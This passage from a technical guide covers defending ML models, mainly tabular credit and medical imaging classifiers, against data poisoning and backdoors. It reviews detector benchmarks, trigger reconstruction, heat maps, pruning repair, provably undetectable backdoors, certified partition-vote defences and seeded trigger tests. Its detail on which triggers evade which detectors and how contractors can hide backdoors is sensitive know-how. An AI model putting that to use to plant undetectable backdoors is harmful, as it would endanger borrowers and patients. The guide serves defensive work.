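| Agents in a simulated world | 2 | 1.00 |
| Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. They cover 17 rounds and omit others, such as one on malicious PDF files. Reese and colleagues count the method as successful in only somewhat more than half of all rounds. Results also varied between teams. In one image round, the best team reached 0.93 and another reached 0.61.

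The two security rounds in the table come closest to fraud detection, but their results were 0.99 and 0.71, so a lender can't tell which result its own model would resemble. NIST warns on the competition's public leaderboard that the scores apply only to the dataset in question and do not measure a detector's general quality. Reese and colleagues likewise found that a technique developed for one kind of data often failed on another until its developers did substantial work to adapt it.

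Even a detector with a good AUROC gives a buyer many false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can catch about 83% of backdoored models while flagging 17% of clean ones. If one purchased model in a hundred has a backdoor, about 95% of the alarms will be false. An alarm therefore justifies asking the seller for the training data but not accusing them.

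Detectors can also miss weak backdoors. The competition mostly used backdoors that worked almost every time, but a fraud ring that submits 50 payments may be satisfied if 15 get through. The evaluators tested detection of weak backdoors on language models left out of the official rounds. For models that answer questions, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05. In a later round with larger models, four detectors scored perfectly on the official test, but the worst of the four did little better than guessing on 12 models with weaker backdoors.

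A reconstructed trigger is more useful than a bare score in one respect, because a person can look at it. In a 2024 competition, entrants tried to reconstruct the triggers of an image model with 16 backdoors, 12 of which the organisers had disclosed to them. A panel of 100 people then tried to identify each reconstructed trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The TrojAI evaluators' entry came second. Among its reconstructions of the disclosed triggers, 92% of the panel recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% to 27% recognised triggers that were textures spread over the whole image. A radiologist might therefore identify a reconstructed metal marker but would be less likely to make sense of a faint frequency trigger.

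### What heat maps can reveal

Heat maps are easier to produce than reconstructed triggers, and many imaging products already display them. Grad-CAM, a common method for making them, measures how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on the activations in each region of the image. Nwadike and colleagues used it on a chest X-ray with and without a trigger in the centre, at three stages of training.

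The heat map concentrated on the middle of the lungs until the trigger was added, which moved the highlighted area towards the breastbone, where the black pixels were. The shift was clearer in a middle layer of the network than in the last one, perhaps because earlier layers respond more to small details. It was also easier to see early in training than late. A standard heat map from the last layer of a fully trained model may therefore be a poor way to detect a trigger.

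The demonstration compared two versions of one example image, but a hospital has only the scan it receives. If that scan carries no trigger, the heat map will look normal even though the model has a backdoor, so reviewing heat maps of ordinary scans provides little evidence that a model is clean.

The location a heat map highlights can also mislead. If the trigger lies over a lung, the highlighted area may look like a real finding. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test triggers in medically plausible places. A frequency trigger has no location, so it may not produce a suspicious spot. Conversely, a highlighted letter at the edge of a film may be a shortcut the model learned by accident rather than a planted trigger. Heat maps are most useful for scans where the model and the radiologist disagree, because those scans are most likely to contain a trigger.

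Many validation reports for tabular models rank the columns by their importance to the model. Pleiter and colleagues found that poisoning left these rankings mostly unchanged. This makes sense, because the rankings average over thousands of rows, very few of which contain the trigger.

### When the training data are also available

A builder who has both the model and its training data can use each to check the other. Suppose the search suggests that renting a home and borrowing for home improvement together act as a trigger. The builder can count the training rows with that combination and check who supplied them and how they are labelled. If 250 such rows came from one broker and all are labelled "repaid", that is much stronger evidence of poisoning than a mask size could provide. The builder can also use the model to check suspicious data. If spectral signatures or activation clustering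 flags a group of records, the builder can copy their shared values into verified rows and compare how many predictions change in the suspect model and in a clean one.

Beatrix automatically examines how a network's activations vary together as it processes records, since records with a trigger should produce unusual correlations. Tajalli and colleagues found that it missed every CatBack model they tested. The highest logarithmic score was 0.11, well below the alarm threshold of 2.

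Most of the Beatrix scores were −0.39, which is the natural logarithm of 0.67. Beatrix also compares classes by their distance from a median, so having only two classes seems to have determined its score, as it did for Neural Cleanse. The forest-cover models are again the only informative ones. They scored between −0.39 and 0.11, so Beatrix failed on them, but the other 12 of the 15 results should not count as evidence against it.

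A different problem arises when the organisation trusts its data but pays someone else to train the model. Berta and colleagues propose that a consumer-protection authority pose as a customer, order a model trained on a known dataset, and compare the result with its own reference models. The authority trains a pool of clean and deliberately poisoned models, fewer than 30 in all. Each model's score is its median distance from the clean ones:

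$$s(\theta)=\operatorname{median}_i\; d(\theta,\theta_i)$$

The distance $d$ measures how differently two models respond to a set of test inputs. The authority picks the threshold that best separates the clean and poisoned models in its pool. The most reliable version used inputs generated from the suspect model and often separated clean from poisoned models completely.

The method is designed for backdoors whose trigger is a whole category of unfamiliar images, such as a type of object that the task doesn't include. Most models on the TrojAI leaderboard had patch triggers, and none had this kind. The tests covered only image classifiers. A hospital that can train 30 reference models has little need for the contractor's model, so the approach makes more sense for a regulator or a group of hospitals that share a supplier.

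### Pruning and fine-tuning

If the builder finds or suspects a backdoor, the simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little longer on a trusted set. This may do little by itself because the trusted set contains no triggered records. The backdoor therefore causes no errors there, and training barely changes the weights behind it. If the builder has reconstructed the trigger, adding it to trusted records with their correct labels can teach the model to ignore it, but only if the reconstruction is close to the real trigger.

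Fine-pruning doesn't require knowing the trigger. The builder runs clean records through the network and removes the least active neurons first, because neurons that respond mainly to the trigger should be inactive on clean records. Fine-tuning on the trusted set then restores the accuracy lost in pruning.

Pleiter and colleagues tried this on an FT-Transformer trained on the forest-cover data, with an impossible value in one column as the trigger. They used 20,000 clean rows for the fine-tuning and set aside a fifth of them for validation.

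| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 92.1% | 4.2% |

The repair nearly eliminated the backdoor, but it also increased the model's errors by about 70%, from 4.6% of rows to 7.9%. Accuracy began to fall as soon as the researchers started pruning neurons, while the attack weakened only after they had removed about 20% of them, and they had to remove half to eliminate it. This suggests that the same neurons served both the backdoor and ordinary predictions. Unlike the researchers, a defender can't measure the attack success rate, so they would see only the falling accuracy and might well stop pruning too early.

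Tajalli and colleagues got much less consistent results with CatBack. They pruned up to 90% of the neurons in the chosen layers and fine-tuned for five passes through the data. Before the repair, every attack in the table below succeeded more than 93% of the time.

| Dataset | SAINT, attack success after repair | SAINT, clean accuracy | FT-Transformer, attack success after repair | FT-Transformer, clean accuracy |
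|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 84% | 88% | 25% | 85% |
| Bank Marketing | 99.96% | 87% | 23% | 81% |
| Credit-card fraud | 91% | 99.95% | 0.15% | 99.95% |
| Forest cover | 66% | 91% | 99% | 79% |
| HIGGS | 78% | 79% | 64% | 77% |
| Poker hands | 66% | 99.96% | 75% | 68% |

Repair worked best for FT-Transformer on the credit-card data, where the repaired model assigned the target class, "fraud", to only 0.15% of triggered payments, about the same as the share of fraud in the data. It worked worst for SAINT on Bank Marketing, where it barely weakened the backdoor but accuracy looked good, so a builder who checked only accuracy would have approved the model.

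The two studies are most comparable on forest cover, where both tried to repair an FT-Transformer. The attack success rate fell to 4% in one and stayed at 99% in the other. A backdoor triggered by a shift across many columns may be harder to remove than one triggered by a single impossible value. But the two teams also pruned different amounts and fine-tuned for different lengths of time, so the trigger may not explain the whole difference. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that complicated datasets involve more of the network's neurons, which would make it harder to remove only the backdoor.

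### Repair or retrain

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. Retraining on verified data avoids this difficulty because it excludes the poisoned records. The builder has to start from fresh parameters or a trusted pretrained model, because early experiments with image classifiers showed that a backdoor can survive when someone adapts a backdoored model to a new task.

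For most tabular models, retraining is better than repair. It is usually quick, and boosted trees have no neurons to prune. The only real drawback is the loss of data. The repair by Pleiter and colleagues needed 20,000 clean rows, and a builder with that many could train a new model on them instead. If the new model is as accurate as the repaired one, there is no reason to keep the repaired one. Neither study compared the two.

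A builder who has traced the suspicious records to one supplier can retrain on the other suppliers' data and keep the old model as evidence. Searching for small input changes that affect the old model but not the new one should produce fewer false triggers than searching the old model alone, since both models have learned the same legitimate patterns.

Repair makes more sense for a large imaging model when the hospital has only a few thousand verified scans, too few to train a replacement. The repaired model may still contain a backdoor, so the hospital should not let it clear scans without a human reader.

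### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even better detectors can't find every backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank hires a contractor to train its loan classifier. The contractor hides a backdoor in the model, then sells applicants instructions for changing the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

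The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" can add a backdoor to any classifier. The altered model's answer differs from the original's only when the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the secret key held by the contractor who trained the model, it is practically impossible to find even one such input, so testing won't reveal the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover a buyer who can inspect the model's parameters.

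The second construction covers that buyer too, even one who also has the training data. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ a backdoored one. For every efficient test $A$ that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(\tilde{h})=1\big]-\Pr\big[A(h)=1\big]\Big|\approx 0$$

The test flags both equally often. The contractor trains on unaltered data with the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers that the method needs.

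The second proof applies to two simple types of model built on randomly chosen features, not to the deep networks or boosted trees that hospitals and lenders commonly use. Both proofs also assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

Most importantly, the attacker in these proofs controls the training. A broker or partner hospital that supplies records can't choose the random numbers or build a signature check into the model. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor in their strict sense, because methods such as spectral signatures exist. That is limited reassurance, since spectral signatures failed to detect CatBack in most tests, even though CatBack has no proof of undetectability. But it means that better ways to detect poisoned data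 remain possible.

The proofs matter most to organisations that outsource training. The signature-based backdoor can survive fine-tuning. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. The contractor could instead prove mathematically that it followed the agreed method with random numbers it did not choose, although producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. Repeating the training and comparing the two models is unreliable for large networks because, as Berta and colleagues note, even runs that follow the agreed method can differ for technical reasons. A lender with a small tabular model can avoid the problem by reviewing the contractor's code and running the training itself with its own random numbers.

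## Training so that a few records cannot decide a prediction

Screening and model inspection depend on recognising poison, and both can miss it. A builder can instead train the model so that a small number of records can't change its prediction, whether or not anyone finds them. Some methods for doing this come with a mathematical guarantee. But any method that limits what a model can learn from 100 poisoned records also limits what it can learn from 100 genuine cases of a rare disease.

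### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method (DPA for short) that works as follows.

1. Assign every record to one of $k$ groups by a fixed rule that depends only on that record. For example, compute a hash of the record, divide it by $k$ and use the remainder as the group number.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give each new input to all $k$ models, let each vote for a class, and choose the class with the most votes. A rule set in advance settles ties.

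Inserting or removing one record changes one group, so it can change only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the leading class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction therefore survives any $r$ insertions or removals as long as

$$r\leq\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $\tau$ is 0 if a tie goes to the leading class and 1 if it goes to the runner-up. The brackets mean rounding down.

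Suppose a lender splits 500,000 past loans into 250 groups of about 2,000 and trains one model on each. For one application, 190 models vote "will default" and 60 vote "will repay". Inserting or removing 65 records could at worst produce a tie at 125 votes each. The prediction is therefore guaranteed not to change after 65 insertions or removals if ties go to "will default", or after 64 if they go to "will repay". Editing a row counts as one removal and one insertion, which may affect two groups, so the guarantee covers only 32 edited rows.

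An attacker could reach every group with 250 records by placing one in each. The lender can make this harder by adding a secret key to the hash, so that outsiders can't tell which group a record will join. On average, 250 records would then reach about 158 groups, still far too many for the guarantee to hold.

The lender can calculate the guarantee without knowing which records are poisoned. If its models vote 190 to 60 and an attacker inserted at most 64 records, models trained without those records would have reached the same decision. The lender can compare this limit of 64 with the record counts on its data map, and send an application to a loan officer when the lead is too small to rule out interference by a particular broker.

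Many lenders need a probability instead of a vote. They can average the models' predicted probabilities of default, each of which lies between 0 and 1. One inserted record can then move the average of 250 models by at most 1/250, or 0.4 percentage points.

The proof also applies to tabular foundation models if the lender splits the context rows. With 2,400 context rows in 12 groups, a false copy of the target row, as in Alparslan's attack, could change only one of 12 votes. Each vote would use less context, but the lender can measure the loss of accuracy without training a model.

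### What the guarantee leaves out

Each model must depend only on its own group. Levine and Feizi adapted an image classifier that rescaled its inputs with constants calculated from the entire training set, so they recalculated the constants for each group. A lender would break this rule by filling in missing incomes with the average of the whole table, because one poisoned row could then affect all 250 models. The lender also has to fix the random seeds and the order of the rows, so that retraining an unchanged group produces the same model.

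For an input that carries a trigger, the guarantee means that the poisoned records did not change the prediction, though the trigger itself may still have changed it. Suppose models trained on clean data vote 190 to 60 for "will default" on an honest application, but 140 to 110 for "will repay" once the applicant overstates their income. The second prediction is wrong, yet the guarantee protects it against 14 or 15 poisoned records. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore claim protection from backdoors only if the trigger would fail against models trained on clean data.

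### The cost in accuracy and computing time

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three image collections. The last column below gives the number of insertions or removals at which half the test images were still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Images | Groups | Training images per group | Clean accuracy | Insertions or removals tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
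| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more groups raises the maximum guarantee of $k/2$ records but gives each model less data. On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the models became so weak that they agreed less often and the guarantee shrank.

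Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest useful number of groups by dividing the dataset's size by the number of records one model needs. A builder can find how many records that is by training single models on smaller and smaller samples. If a scorecard needs 2,000 rows, a lender with 500,000 can make 250 groups. If an X-ray classifier needs 20,000 scans, a hospital with 100,000 can make only five, and even a unanimous vote would then withstand only two poisoned scans.

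More complex voting schemes may not improve much on DPA. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each part of the data in several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on any defence. If the conjecture is right, DPA is already within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the learning method that needs the least data.

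Wang and Feizi ran the largest test, on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with three groups and 18.3% with 16. Computing time was a smaller problem. Using narrower networks for the smaller groups cut total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9, although classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14. A lender can train 250 small tree models quickly, so it is also more likely to run short of data than of computing time.

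They also planted backdoors. The triggers were a black square 16 pixels wide and a single black pixel, in images 64 pixels wide.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large square | 32 | 70% | 23% |
| Large square | 128 | 95% | 84% |
| Large square | 384 | 98% | 97% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 81% | 2% |

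The guarantee for 16 groups covers at most eight records. The vote helped against the weak trigger well beyond that limit but soon stopped helping against the strong one. Splitting the data leaves the poisoning rate in each group roughly unchanged but reduces the number of poisoned records per model. It therefore helps when a model needs a minimum number of poisoned records to learn the trigger, as the earlier evidence suggests. These attack success rates came with poor accuracy on clean images, fewer than one in five of which the 16-group vote classified correctly.

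### Rare diseases and rare fraud

Suppose a bank has 500,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. With 250 groups, each model trains on about four frauds, and a few train on none. Most models would probably vote "legitimate" almost every time, so the bank would miss most fraud. The guarantee would still look excellent, because overturning a vote of 250 to 0 takes at least 125 inserted records. A bank that uses DPA should therefore report accuracy and the guarantee separately for fraudulent payments.

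With ten groups, each model would see about 100 frauds, but the guarantee could never cover more than five records. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in data about linked items, few of which have labels. When an attacker could alter both labels and links, the data allowed only about ten groups, and hardly any predictions had a guarantee against even one change. A fraud model that uses links between accounts may have the same problem.

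A trusted set can ease the shortage. The bank can give every model the same 1,000 frauds if its own investigators have verified them, and split only the outside data, because the proof counts only records that an attacker could have inserted or removed. Fraud would then be overrepresented in each group, so the bank would have to correct the predicted probabilities. The guarantee would fail if an insider had altered the verified cases.

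A hospital that trusts its scans but not its labelling contractor can use Levine and Feizi's variant of DPA, in which a network first learns visual features from all the images without labels, and only the labels are then split into groups. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, and predictions for half the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker can also alter images.

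The usual proof assumes that one false label can change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many false labels each model can withstand. With this method, ten groups on CIFAR-10 tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 groups did under the usual proof. Using fewer groups would also leave more rare cases in each. But the main calculation is exact only for idealised networks of infinite width, so a hospital can't apply it directly to a standard image model.

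### Random samples and added noise

Random subsampling replaces the fixed groups with many random samples and trains one model on each. Levine and Feizi compared the two methods for a set of 60,000 images, 200 of them with false labels, where each model trains on 50 images. False labels would reach 15.4% of the models with random samples and at most 16.7% with fixed groups. Random sampling does slightly better, but it needs many more models to estimate the vote reliably, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

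Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, trained 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They also added random noise to the training images and to each new image, so that the guarantee covers the effect of the trigger itself. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, more than 45% of test images were still classified correctly with a guarantee when 2% of the training images carried clean-label poison. An earlier method that added noise without subsampling gave no guarantees when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

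This guarantee holds only if the trigger and the change to each poisoned image stay within a size limit. In the digit test, the limit is equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white. A metal marker in a scan or a different loan purpose in a table would far exceed it. Covering larger triggers requires more noise, and with too much noise the models can't recognise the images.

Another approach needs only one model. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues calculate a range that contains every set of parameters the model could end up with after any permitted change to the data. Their most precise version took 54 minutes for a ten-parameter model, 128 training points and one false label. A faster version took two seconds, but its range was 22 times as wide. An earlier paper on the approach, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*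 (2024), tests it on a public tabular dataset and on retinal scans, which are closer to financial and clinical data. But in the tabular experiment, the attacker could shift values in 100 records by only 0.01, which is too little for most of the tabular triggers described earlier.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The usual training method caps each record's effect on every update to the parameters and then adds random noise. If $A$ and $B$ are datasets that differ in one record, and $M$ is the training method, then for any set $S$ of possible results

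$$\Pr[M(A)\in S]\leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(B)\in S]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that one record has little influence, and $\delta$ allows for a small probability of failure. If $\delta$ is zero, applying the inequality $m$ times shows that $m$ poisoned records can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$.

Suppose a model trained on clean data would have a 5% chance of approving a particular application with a trigger. With $\varepsilon=1$, three poisoned records raise the limit on that chance to 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, ten records can raise the chance to at most 5.5%, but 250 could raise it to as much as 61%. Keeping the effect of 250 records small would take $\varepsilon$ of about 0.001, and the noise needed for that could also hide 250 genuine cases of a disease.

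These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may do much less. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) is part of a line of work that, according to Rose and Oprea, makes such guarantees easier to calculate for the usual private training method. Sosnin and colleagues warn that private training can also introduce discriminatory effects. A builder should therefore train the model with and without the noise and compare overall accuracy, results for rare diseases, and results for small groups of borrowers.

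### Restricting the model

Choosing a simple model doesn't by itself limit the influence of individual records. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives examples from handwriting data in which changing one training label reverses a linear classifier's prediction for a test point.

A stronger penalty on large weights may not help either. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analysed a linear model in which the trigger raises the output by an average of $\mu$ and the output varies across records with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attack succeeds with probability $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A stronger penalty reduces $\mu$, but at realistic settings it tended to reduce $\sigma$ proportionally more, so the attack worked more often. Their theory assumes that the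 columns carry no information about the label, unlike those in a real credit table, but they saw the same tendency on CIFAR-10.

Monotonic constraints are more useful in credit scoring. They force the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a column increases, so that a higher income, for example, never raises the predicted risk. Suppose the trigger is a stated income of exactly $3,217. Without the constraint, a tree model can learn a narrow dip in risk at that value. With the constraint, a model that predicts low risk at $3,217 must also predict low risk at every higher income when the other columns are the same, and those predictions would fit the real defaulters with those incomes poorly.

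The constraint doesn't stop a trigger made from blank fields, or one made from housing status and loan purpose, because those categories have no order. It is also less suitable for many clinical measurements, such as blood pressure, which can be dangerous when very low or very high. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how well the rule fits the data, and a builder can measure the loss by training with and without the constraint.

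A builder can also set a minimum number of rows for each leaf, the final group into which a decision tree sorts a row. Suppose 250 poisoned rows labelled "repaid" share a leaf with 750 genuine rows, 60% of which defaulted. The predicted default rate falls to 45%, whereas a leaf containing only the poisoned rows would predict zero. This protection may still fail in boosted trees, which add up many such shifts. A high minimum also has a drawback, since a tree that needs 1,000 rows per leaf cannot isolate a disease with only 200 cases.

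### Many small suppliers or one large one

When many suppliers each provide a modest share of the data, the builder can put all of a supplier's records in the same group. Each supplier can then change at most one vote, however many records it poisons. Suppose 50 hospitals each train a model on their own 20,000 scans, and the models vote 38 to 12. The prediction stays the same even if 12 or 13 hospitals are dishonest, depending on the tie rule. A hospital that poisons 250 scans can change only its own model's vote, but if the scans were split randomly, those 250 could reach most of the groups.

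Some suppliers provide too little data to train a useful model, so they can be grouped. A lender with 500 brokers could assign ten to each of 50 groups, and one dishonest broker would still affect only one vote. The lender must first establish who the brokers are, because a firm trading under ten names could otherwise influence ten votes.

The loss of accuracy depends on how much the suppliers differ. A model trained on data from a children's hospital may do badly on adults, and if only two specialist centres treat a rare disease, the other 48 models can outvote the two centres' models on every case. Adding verified cases of the disease to every group would also help here.

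Grouping by supplier helps little when one company provides most of the data, and not at all when it is the only supplier. The builder can instead divide the data by branch, scanner or month, depending on who could write each part. Wang and Feizi mention Temporal Aggregation, which trains models on data from different periods and protects against attackers who start too late or don't continue for long enough. An employee who can write only current records and has access for two months can affect only two of 24 monthly models.

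A person who can edit the finished export can change rows in every group, however the builder divides it. The lender in the earlier example had a guarantee against only 32 edited rows, which does not cover an attacker who edits 250. Against that attacker, comparing the export with its source records is a better use of the lender's time than training more models.

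## Testing the checks, accepting the model and monitoring it in use

When the checks find no poison, either the data is clean or the checks can't detect the trigger. A builder can tell these apart only by planting triggers and counting how many the checks find. The count is then part of the evidence for accepting or refusing the model.

### The seeded test

1. Copy the dataset to an isolated machine that can't write to the training database or the live system.
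2. Ask someone who doesn't run the checks to plant a known trigger in the copy, changing only what a person on the data map could change.
3. Run the whole pipeline on the copy, from range checks and screening to training, model inspection and human review. The reviewers shouldn't know which copies contain a trigger.
4. Measure the attack success rate, compare it with that of a model trained on an unaltered copy, and record whether the pipeline found the trigger.
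5. Repeat with other triggers, then destroy the copies and every model trained on them.

Step 5 matters because a seeded model has a real backdoor, and several employees know its trigger. The builder should never sign a seeded copy with the key used for real datasets, so that the training software rejects the copy if someone moves it by mistake. The list of missed triggers also needs protection, since an insider who read it would know what gets through.

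The team has to define what counts as finding a trigger before testing starts. Screening may flag 3,000 records when reviewers have time to read only 100, so a trigger should count as found only if someone following the normal procedure would have stopped the data or the model.

If the model never learns a trigger, the checks do no harm by missing it, so that trial should not count for or against them. The danger is when there are enough poisoned rows for the model to learn the trigger but too few for the checks to find it. A builder can look for this range by planting the same trigger in 25, 50, 100 and 250 rows of separate copies of the dataset.

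A lender whose tree model trains in ten minutes can train 60 seeded models in ten hours, although reviewing the results takes longer. If an X-ray model takes a day to train, 60 trials take two months on one machine. Planting several triggers in each copy saves time, but the triggers share a training run and may affect one another, so they aren't independent trials.

Abtahi and colleagues recommend similar exercises as staff training. A security team simulates a poisoning attempt, and clinical and technical staff practise recognising it.

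### How many trials are enough

The earlier formula for comparing records with their sources also gives the number of seeded trials needed, with the pipeline's miss rate in place of the poisoning rate. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the formula gives 58.4 independent trials without a failure, which the paper rounds up to 60. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 such trials, and showing that it is below 0.2% takes about 1,500.

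The test is still useful if the pipeline misses a few triggers. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) sets out the exact calculation for pass/fail trials, known as the Clopper–Pearson limit. If the pipeline finds $k$ of $m$ triggers, the lower 95% limit on its detection rate is the 5% quantile of a $\mathrm{Beta}(k,\,m-k+1)$ distribution. One minus that limit is the upper 95% limit on the miss rate.

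| Triggers missed out of 60 | Observed miss rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 10% | 18.8% |

One trigger planted in 250 rows counts as one trial, not 250, because a check mostly finds or misses the rows together.

The formula also assumes that every trial is equally likely to fail. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues call their use of it a rule of thumb, because a 17-year-old is more likely to pass for an adult than a 12-year-old. Some triggers are likewise easier to miss than others. If a lender plants 20 impossible values, 20 rare combinations and 20 patterns of missing values and finds them all, the average miss rate for that mixture is below 5%. For rare combinations alone, the miss rate could be as high as 14%, because only 20 were tested. The test sets no limit on the miss rate for a kind of trigger that the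 lender didn't plant, such as CatBack's row-by-row shift.

The builder should fix every alarm threshold before the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold afterwards can make a system look more reliable than it is. If the lender loosens a threshold until the pipeline catches all 60 triggers, the lender needs to test the new setting on 60 new ones. The old triggers are still worth keeping for tests of later versions, because adding triggers to a test that allows no misses can only make it harder to pass.

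### Why detection rates can't be multiplied

Suppose screening misses 20% of triggers and model inspection misses 30%. Multiplying the two suggests that only 6% get past both, but that is correct only if a trigger that escapes one check is no more likely than any other to escape the second. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the miss rates for a particular kind of trigger, and let a bar mean the average over all kinds. If the checks fail independently within each kind, then

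$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=\overline{m_1 m_2}=\bar m_1\,\bar m_2+\operatorname{Cov}(m_1,m_2)$$

The covariance is positive when the same kinds of trigger are hard for both checks.

| Kind of trigger | Screening misses | Inspection misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious (half of the triggers) | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Subtle (the other half) | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | **10%** |

The true joint miss rate in this example is 10%, not 6%. In the worst case, every trigger that escapes screening also escapes inspection, and the rate is 20%.

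Real checks often share weaknesses. Neither Neural Cleanse nor Beatrix can flag a backdoor in a model with only two classes. In Tamang's test, spectral signatures and activation clustering both failed when half the target class was poisoned. Counting the triggers that get past the whole pipeline avoids the need to estimate how the checks' failures overlap.

### Testing on an independent trusted set

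A seeded test measures how well the checks work, but the builder also has to test the model that will go into use. The trusted set for this test should come from a source that supplied no training data, and its labels should be verified by people who did not label the training data. If the same contractor labelled both datasets, its mistakes or tampering could appear in both.

The set needs enough cases of the outcome that matters. Among 2,000 randomly chosen X-rays, perhaps 100 show pneumonia. If the model detects 90 of those, the sampling error in its detection rate is about three percentage points. With 400 verified pneumonia cases and the same detection rate, the error falls to 1.5 points.

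Good results on these records establish only clean accuracy, so the builder should add each suspicious pattern found by screening or trigger reconstruction to the records and test the model again. For example, if adding a combination of housing status and loan purpose to the records of 400 verified defaulters changes 70 predictions to "will repay", but changes only ten in a model trained without the purchased data, the builder should explain the difference of 60 before anyone approves the model.

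### Two acceptance files

An acceptance file lists what the organisation claims about the model, the evidence for each claim and the doubt that remains. It should also record the hashes of the dataset, code and finished model, so that an approval can't be applied to a different version.

In this invented example, a lender has trained a default model on 400,000 of its own loans and 100,000 bought from another lender.

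| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The purchased rows are the ones the original lender released | The original lender confirmed the sale, and its signed Merkle root matches | Its own staff could have altered rows before signing |
| The purchased labels are correct | 3,000 random rows match the payment ledger | Up to 100 false labels could remain |
| The checks find triggers that applicants could use | The pipeline found all 60 seeded triggers | A miss rate of up to 5%, and no evidence on other kinds of trigger |
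| A few inserted rows can't reverse most decisions | 250 models vote, and most decisions withstand 40 insertions | An employee who edits the export can reach every group |
| The model predicts default accurately | 5,000 verified loans from an independent source | The test loans probably contain no trigger |

In one of the forest-cover experiments, 37 poisoned rows were enough to plant a backdoor. The second row has 100 false labels, so that check alone can't justify approval. The lender accepts the model for small loans and sends larger ones to a loan officer, which limits what an attacker could gain from each application.

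A hospital has trained a pneumonia classifier on scans from its own archive and four partners. It wants to use the model to help radiologists and, later, to clear normal scans without a human reader.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The scans are unaltered | Hashes match, and each partner compared a sample with its archive | A physical marker would already be in the original scan |
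| The diagnoses are correct | Radiologists reread 300 scans from each partner without finding an error | Up to 1% of a partner's labels could be false, and rereading can't find clean-label poisoning |
| The checks find marks and faint shading | The pipeline found 19 of 20 seeded triggers | A miss rate of up to 22% |
| The model detects pneumonia | It found 360 of 400 verified cases from a hospital outside the group | No test of an unknown trigger |

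The hospital accepts the model as a second reader, with a radiologist reading every scan before seeing the model's result. It does not let the model clear scans alone, because a possible miss rate of 22% is too high when no radiologist would be there to notice the disease.

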